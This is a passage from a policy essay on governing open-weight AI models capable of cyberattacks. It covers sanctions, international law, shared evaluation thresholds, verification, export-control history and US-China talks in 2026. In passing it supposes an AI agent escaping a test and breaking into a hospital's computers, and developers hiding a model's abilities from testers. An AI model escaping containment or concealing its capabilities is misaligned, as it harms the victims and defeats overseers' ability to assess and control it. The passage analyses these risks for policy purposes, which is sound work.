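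Other American rules target developers. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded in 2025 that no export control would restrict renting computing power in itself once the government withdrew the Biden administration's rule on AI exports. In guidance that year, Commerce warned cloud companies about customers who train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons work, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres also mainly targets Chinese developers.

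A criminal who uses K3.1 Pro doesn't have to train it, so he needs far less hardware than its developer did. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would fit on a dozen of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. That takes two ordinary AI servers, and many legitimate customers rent as much, so the rental wouldn't stand out. Successful attacks in the British tests cost about $42 each, so the bill wouldn't stand out either.

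Identity checks therefore help mainly after an attack, when police want to know who rented the machine. They would deter careless criminals more than a group that has stolen documents or a reseller willing to rent on its behalf. A company that hosts the model can do more because it can look for requests that resemble an intrusion, whereas the owner of a bare rented server normally can't see what the customer asks the model to do.

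### Sharing threat reports

A company that has been attacked can tell others which flaw the intruders used and which internet addresses they came from. The next target can then block the intruders, whatever model they used. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and regulatory penalties for sharing such reports.

Congress has renewed this law for only a few months at a time. After it lapsed in October 2025, Congress revived it until the end of January 2026. It lapsed again briefly, and Congress then extended it to 30 September. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that companies can't make long-term plans on this basis. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the House voted in September to extend the law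 to 11 December, in a spending bill that President Trump was expected to sign. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has repeatedly resisted renewing the law unchanged.

Industry groups warn that companies would share less without the protection. Computer Weekly reports that the 2025 lapse apparently had only a limited effect on sharing. However, companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection.

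Reports about unrepaired flaws need coordination too, since several teams with similar models will find the same bugs and send them to the same overworked maintainer. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse to reduce such duplication and decide which repairs come first. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the clearinghouse's launch to 14 July and says that companies take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws but gave no figures.

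A central list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to foreign spies. Companies may also hesitate to report flaws because the order gives the NSA a consulting role, and the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones. They will want to know whether the NSA may keep a flaw secret in order to exploit it.

### Attribution and sanctions

A government has to identify an attacker before it can punish them, and a published model makes this harder. No provider holds account records, and an AI agent can write fluent English and work around the clock, so investigators lose the clues they used to get from spelling mistakes and office hours. They can still examine the rented servers, the payments and the choice of victims. Traces of Kimi on an attacker's machine would not reveal the attacker's nationality, just as the use of Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign did not show that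 the attackers were American.

Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution works against criminals who live in, or travel to, a country that will arrest them. Governments usually sanction those who stay in Russia or China. In January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company it accused of supporting the hacking group Flax Typhoon. The sanctions freeze the company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, which hurts a business with foreign customers far more than it would hurt an intelligence officer.

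Sanctioning a developer for publishing a model would be a bigger step. It could cost Moonshot the licence fees it hopes to collect from large hosts, and might make the company more cautious next time. But export restrictions did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

Sanctioning the published weights themselves would probably fail in court. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, published software that hides the movement of cryptocurrency, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder money. An American appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. It held that the program's unchangeable code was not property because nobody could own or control it. Copies of a model's weights on thousands of private machines raise a similar problem.

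### Whether publishing a model could breach international law

A government could also argue that China breaches a duty to prevent harm to other states when it lets its companies publish such models. The argument starts from the Corfu Channel case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court said that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states.

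Governments disagree about whether this is a binding rule in cyberspace. UN experts agreed on a similar principle in 2015, but only as a voluntary norm. France and the Netherlands treat the rule as binding. The United States and Britain have said they don't see enough state practice to establish a binding rule, so it would be awkward for the United States to accuse China of breaking one.

If the duty does exist, someone who thinks publication could breach it might compare a model to a polluting factory. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged farms across the American border. Chinese officials can read the British tests and know what K3.1 Pro can do. They also have power over the developer and have discussed limits on open release, so they could have stopped the model's release. By this argument, a government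 that knowingly lets a company release a dangerous product worldwide is responsible for the damage.

On the opposing reading, a model differs from fumes because it does no damage until somebody decides to attack with it. That person may live in a third country and rent servers in a fourth, in which case the attack does not come from Chinese territory. Knowing that someone somewhere will misuse a model is also much vaguer than knowing about mines in a particular channel. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a leading study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its legal experts rejected a general duty to prevent attacks that nobody has yet planned.

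The wider reading would also apply to other countries. The American company Rapid7 publishes Metasploit, a collection of working exploits that both security testers and criminals use. In 2017 North Korean hackers built the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, around an exploit that the NSA had developed and failed to keep secret. No government is known to have held the United States legally responsible.

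The narrower reading fits existing law better, because states have not treated the publication of dual-use software as a wrongful act. China's position would be weaker if its officials knew that a particular group was attacking hospitals from servers in Shanghai and did nothing. It would be weaker still if they gave another state a model to help with a specific unlawful attack. If they ordered a developer to publish a model, the publication could count as an act of the state. Chinese law may give them the power to order this, but having that power is not enough to make a developer's publication an act of the state.

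If a state breaches international law, the victim state may take proportionate countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. But a government can refuse visas or stop trading with a company without proving a breach, and most sanctions rely on that freedom.

### Organisations that cannot afford the defences

Sanctions and legal claims depend on who built or used the model, but patching, login checks, monitoring and shared warnings work against any attacker, including one who uses Claude or no AI. Large banks and software companies can pay for all four of these defenses.

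Executive Order 14409 names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that need help getting security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It provides no new money and only requires the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for developing AI tools to find flaws. Volunteer maintainers also need help. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes bug-reporting programmes, including curl's, shutting down because of the backlog.

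Giving a rural hospital access to Mythos Preview would do little to protect it. The hospital can't rewrite the software in its scanners, and it may have nobody to install a fix overnight and check that the machines work in the morning. Public money would help more if it paid maintainers and equipment suppliers to fix their products and deliver the updates automatically, since one fix can then protect every hospital that uses the same software.

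## How governments could agree on common technical standards

Fast repairs protect people from models that are already public, while supporters of shared limits want to influence what developers publish next. They argue that no government can do this alone. The US government can shut off an American model in an evening, but it could not keep Kimi K3.1 Pro off the internet. China's government could have held that model back but has no such power over a developer in California or Paris. MacCarthy's proposal for a neutral technical body to set standards for both countries fits this reasoning.

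If the United States withholds a capability for 12 months and Chinese developers can match it in five, people are protected for only five months. If China follows the same rule and the fastest developers elsewhere need 14 months, people are protected for the full 12. It is enough for now that these two countries follow the rule, because so few others can build such models.

The agreement also has to survive each government's temptation to break it. Suppose that a country gains b, in influence and sales, when its developers publish a powerful model, and that each country suffers harm h from attackers once either has published. One country's results are then:

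| Its choice | The other country withholds | The other country publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | −h |
| Publish | b − h | b − h |

If the other country publishes its model, withholding achieves nothing, because attackers have a model anyway. If the other country withholds, a government gains by publishing only when it values the influence (b) more than it fears the attacks (h). A government that fears the attacks more will therefore keep its promise to withhold as long as it expects the other to do the same, while one that values the influence more will break its promise whatever the other does.

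Beijing has so far acted as though b were larger. Webster points out that open release helps Chinese start-ups attract investors and talent, and may bring cloud customers to Alibaba. A bargain to withhold weights would also require China to give up much more than the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best weights private so that they can sell access to them. China would presumably want something in return, most obviously looser chip controls. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept those controls out of the September 2026 talks.

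### What a common standard would contain

Governments agree more on which AI risks matter than on how to measure them. The code of practice under the EU AI Act lists "cyber offence" among four risks that its signatories must assess. China's cybersecurity standards committee included the use of models in cyberattacks in its September 2025 AI safety framework. Neither document defines the risk precisely enough to ensure that two laboratories would classify the same model in the same way.

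Translation adds to the problem. Webster notes that "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin, and Chinese safety tests often cover politically sensitive content as well as hacking. A definition based on what a model can be shown to do would avoid this confusion. For example, a model might count as dangerous if it can, without human help, exploit a recently disclosed flaw in software with its usual protections on, or complete an intrusion into a network with working defences. Moonshot's tests of K3.1 Pro measured something close to the first ability, and AISI's newer tests on simulated networks measure something close to the second.

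Some of the tests already exist. ExploitBench is public, so a laboratory in Beijing can run it as easily as one in London. Governments have not agreed on the conditions. In their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI capped each attempt on the simulated network at 100 million tokens. They also ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted. Choices like these can decide the result. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

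1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

so the same model might pass under a rule that allows one attempt and fail under a rule that allows ten.

A threshold needs more tasks than the current tests contain. ExploitBench has 41. If a model simply passed or failed each task and scored about 50 per cent, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.15

or 15 points either way. Partial credit narrows this somewhat. But with a limit of 50 per cent, a developer could dispute almost any score between 35 and 65, a range that includes those of GPT-5.5, GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 384 tasks.

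The two countries would also have to choose between a fixed threshold and a moving one. Moonshot promised only that its published weights would not advance the state of the art, so its limit rises whenever a closed American model improves. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed fixed "yellow" and "red" lines for several dangers, including cyberattack. The laboratory reported at the time that none of the models it had tested crossed a red line. Negotiators could start from this Chinese proposal, although no law in either country uses its lines.

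Developers have already tried most of the measures that governments could require for models above a threshold. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, Moonshot removed security material from its training data, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Each company chose its own measure and could drop it for the next model.

A waiting period would be the easiest duty to write into an agreement. It could require a developer to give defenders in both countries access to a model some months before publishing the weights, so that they could repair the flaws it finds. A duty to remove training data is harder to specify, because much of a model's hacking skill comes from learning ordinary programming. It would make more sense to test the trained model. Testers could spend a fixed sum on further training to try to restore the missing skill, then apply the threshold to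 the retrained model.

### Checking compliance

A useful check on a model has to take place before its weights are published. Anyone can test a published model, so a government that broke an agreement by allowing a dangerous release would soon be caught, but by then attackers would have the weights, which nobody could recall.

Such a check is easier for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer that plans to publish its weights next month gives up little by showing them to testers now. The testers could record the file's hash, and on release day anyone could confirm that the published file was the one they had tested. OpenAI or Anthropic would take a much bigger risk by handing over weights that they never mean to publish. Testers, especially those from a rival state, would have to work on site, on the company's machines.

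When testers use a hosted model over the internet, the provider could give them a weaker version or change the model the following week. They would need inspectors inside the company to be sure that other users get the model they tested.

A movement to embed independent evaluators in AI companies has begun in the United States. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations ask every leading AI company to admit them. They say evaluators should keep editorial control of their reports, and their pay should not depend on what they find. They also want each company to admit several evaluating organisations with different expertise, none of which it owns or governs.

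Those conditions deal with companies that might influence their examiners, but an agreement between rivals also has to deal with governments that might do so. Chinese law can compel Chinese evaluators to help the intelligence services, and Beijing would suspect American evaluators of working for the NSA. Mixed teams would help, as would evaluators from a country that both sides deal with, such as Singapore, but no such arrangement exists for AI models.

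Inspectors could also look for undeclared training. Training a new base model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to hide. But Z.ai roughly doubled GLM's exploit score without changing the base model, and further training of that kind can take far less computing power. Counting chips would therefore work better for detecting the training of a new base model than for detecting further training that improves an existing model's hacking ability.

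### Joint testing among allies

Britain and the United States built up their joint testing over several years. Britain launched its institute in November 2023, and the US government set up the body now called CAISI soon afterwards. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum committing them to at least one joint test. Later that year they published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. Both companies had volunteered their models.

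By July 2026 the partners could test Kimi K3 and publish results within a week of Moonshot's announcement. They used the same benchmarks, simulated network and method of combining scores. They had also been exchanging signals intelligence since the 1940s, which presumably made it easier to share hacking tests. Few other pairs of countries have this advantage, and the United States and China certainly do not.

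A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the name changed after a meeting in San Diego, where Britain also became the network's coordinator. The new name, which drops the word "safety", describes the work more accurately because the network compares methods and does not approve models.

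The members have run three joint exercises. The first, in November 2024, was a small pilot. The second, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, published in July 2025, is the most relevant to hacking. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that it tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

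AISI says the July exercise was meant to refine the members' testing methods. A common threshold depends on this work, because governments can't enforce a limit if their laboratories get different scores for the same model.

The United States remains a member of the network but is not on the published lists of participants in either 2025 exercise. It seems to have preferred working directly with Britain on the most sensitive tests. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and companies and civil society groups attended. China does not belong to the network, but several Chinese institutes formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025.

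### Bodies in which China takes part

American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together in a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where national standards bodies vote. The committee has agreed on a common vocabulary for AI and on ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI risks. Auditors can certify companies under this standard, and Anthropic received certification in January 2025. The certificate confirms that Anthropic has procedures for managing risk, but doesn't measure how well Mythos 5 can hack.

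ISO/IEC 15408, an older standard known as the Common Criteria, sets out how laboratories should test the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, so a company doesn't have to repeat every test in each market. China adopted the text as a national standard but stayed out of the recognition agreement and runs its own certification. AI testing could easily go the same way, with rival states using the same procedure but not accepting each other's results.

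The United Nations offers broader membership but less technical detail. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, while China supported the UN process. The panel could help governments agree on how fast AI's hacking skills are improving. But the General Assembly limited both bodies to non-military matters, so neither covers hacking by armies and intelligence services.

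The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the nearest Chinese equivalent to CAISI's public testing. CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes the programme and its earlier results. In July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

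| CAICT's risk tier | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

CAICT put 11 of the 15 models in the medium or high tier, so Chinese institutions do not only praise Chinese models. It also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200 per cent more often under manipulation. But CAICT anonymised most of its results, so a foreign government can't repeat those tests on the same models and compare. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 per cent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories". A British laboratory would probably not count all of these as dangerous.

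Companies sign up for the 2026 round voluntarily and receive certificates. ChinAI also cites the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan, who says that Chinese rules for the most advanced AI don't require regular adversarial testing and rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report to the government promptly. If a shared standard required such testing, Beijing would have to accept a requirement it doesn't yet impose on its own developers. The same is largely true of Washington, whose review of new models is voluntary.

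### The Wassenaar control on intrusion software

Governments have tried before to agree on limits for hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, that keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export needs a licence. It isn't a treaty, and each member writes the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools related to "intrusion software" because European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

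To meet the definition of intrusion software, software had to evade detection or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or alter data, or change a program's normal operation so that the program ran instructions from outside. The drafters tried to spare ordinary researchers by leaving the intrusion software itself uncontrolled. The licence requirement applied instead to products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, and to the technology for developing it.

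That last item alarmed defenders because "technology" in export law includes technical information, and a good report of a flaw often explains how to exploit it. A researcher in Berlin might need a licence before sending such a report to a software company in California. Two employees of the same company in different countries might need one to discuss an attack in progress. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, Google said it might have to request thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal complexity.

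The department withdrew its proposal, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", meaning reports to people responsible for fixing a flaw, and for "cyber incident response". They also replaced "operating" and "communicating with" in the software control with the narrower "command and control", but kept the control on products for generating or delivering intrusion software. The American rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. By comparison, open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in about five months.

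The 2017 fix worked because it depended on why one person was sending information to another. That test is harder to apply to a published model, which goes to everyone at once, whatever their reasons. An AI rule that copied the 2017 wording could protect a laboratory that shares a hacking model with a software maker, but it wouldn't help officials decide whether to let anyone publish the weights. Wassenaar's lists also exclude software in the public domain, so they don't cover free exploit collections such as Metasploit and probably wouldn't cover open weights.

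China has never belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its absence mattered less in 2013, when the spyware that worried members came largely from European companies, whose governments could refuse them licences. Most of the leading open-weight models now come from China, so a Wassenaar control on them would not bind the country that publishes the most.

Inviting China might not solve the problem, because the members decide by consensus. Russia has made agreement much harder since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and some members have adopted matching controls on new technologies outside the arrangement. Countries can also follow the lists without joining, as Israel does. But a licensing system stops only the sales that a government wants to stop, and Israeli officials licensed exports of the NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which some customers then used against journalists.

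### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools in February 2024. Its participants accept that police forces and intelligence agencies will buy such tools, and the process sets out how those agencies should behave. More than 20 states, not including China, backed a voluntary code of practice in April 2025. Under the code, a state should oversee its own agencies' use of the tools, avoid irresponsible suppliers, and use export controls and other laws against abuse.

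The code relies on governments' power as customers. A spyware company that loses Britain and France as buyers has a reason to improve, but Moonshot gives its weights away, so it loses very little when a government declines to download them. The more useful idea for AI is to separate possession from conduct. Governments that would never give up hacking models might still promise not to use them against hospitals or hand them to criminal groups.

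### The US-China talks of 2026

In May 2024, under President Biden, American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) overlooks the Geneva meeting when it describes the September 2026 talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue. The September talks do appear to be the first to produce a standing arrangement.

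On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The experts they spoke to saw cybersecurity as possible common ground because both countries have systems to protect.

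Trump and Xi agreed on a communication channel at their Washington summit. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with a meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents the channel would be used for, or what each side would tell the other.

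The two governments would have to settle this before the channel could be of much use. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory escapes from a test and breaks into an American hospital's computers. Without a message from Beijing, American officials might take it for a state attack and retaliate. A prompt explanation could prevent that, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same explanation. American officials would believe it only if they could check some of it, for example against the laboratory's logs.

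A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, says the September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on military crisis communications, which might make another declined call less likely.

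On the day the agreement became public, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States was at least a year ahead. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he said. If he meant this as policy, it rules out sharing models but not necessarily test methods.

Bessent sounded more open in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Reuters story *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. This was the closest either government had publicly come to a common test.

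Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed a person should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a shared test, a hacking threshold or limits on publishing model weights.

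Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Bessent said in an interview that it covers "major military actions", but did not say whether a cyberattack would count. Even if it did, the understanding wouldn't affect a criminal who used K3.1 Pro. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

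Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. That would be sensible, but at the current rate of progress in AI, another open-weight model could match today's best closed ones before the negotiators got to discussing AI standards.

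### Why governments might refuse

Governments want hacking capabilities for themselves. The Chinese army has asked for DeepSeek on a cyber range, and the NSA breaks into foreign networks. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, and that this makes aggressive joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

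This is a serious objection to banning possession of such models, but a much weaker one to limiting their publication. An intelligence agency gains nothing when criminals can download a tool as good as its own, and if its targets fix their systems in response, it may lose access to them. Governments already make this distinction with advanced weapons, which they keep while restricting who may buy them.

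A narrower promise has had mixed results. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by Chinese groups, but the decline had begun about a year before the agreement. By late 2018, a senior NSA official said China had broken the agreement. It may have led to some restraint for a few years. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, which is probably why both leaders could accept it.

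Officials also worry that tests will reveal secrets. A test built on unrepaired flaws would reveal those flaws to the other side, so a shared test should use only flaws that maintainers have already fixed, as ExploitBench does. A harder problem is that a good hacking test is also good training material. If CAISI gave Chinese laboratories a large set of realistic simulated networks, they could use them to train their next models, much as Z.ai used programming environments to improve GLM.

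The two sides could instead publish a description of the test and each build their own version. They could calibrate the versions by running both on several models whose weights are public. This would reveal a little about each side's methods but none of the private tasks. The United States uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered," so it would need a separate, less sensitive test for this.

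Finally, an agreement can't withdraw K3.1 Pro. If negotiators set the threshold below what that model can do, developers would have to withhold models that gave attackers nothing new, and Chinese companies would have good reason to complain. The threshold would therefore have to be higher, and attackers would keep the capabilities below it. They could also train K3.1 Pro further. An agreement would be useful for restricting later models, but each powerful model released before governments sign would make it less useful.

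An agreement to withhold model weights would also have to include a commitment to guard them, because a single theft would have the same effect as a deliberate release if the thief put the weights online.

### Steps that need trust

Some forms of cooperation ask almost nothing of the other side's honesty.

| Step | What each side has to take on trust |
|---|---|
| Publishing test methods | Nothing |
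| Testing each other's published weights | Nothing, since both have the same file |
| Reporting flaws in open-source software to its maintainers | Very little, since the maintainers can check each report |
| Waiting a fixed time before publishing weights | Little, since everyone sees an early release, though nobody can reverse it |
| Warning each other about accidents | That the warning is true |
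| Exchanging scores for unreleased models | That the developer tested its real model and did not hide its abilities |
| Removing hacking material from training data | That the training records are complete, unless testers measure the result |
| Withholding a model from everyone outside the government | That officials do not pass it to favoured hackers |

CAICT and CAISI could begin without a treaty by each running ExploitBench on the published weights of K3.1 Pro, with the same number of attempts and the same token limit. Neither would need the other's permission or have to reveal a secret. If their scores differed by 20 points, they would have found a problem that would make any threshold their governments agreed on unworkable, and engineers could work on it while diplomats negotiated other issues.
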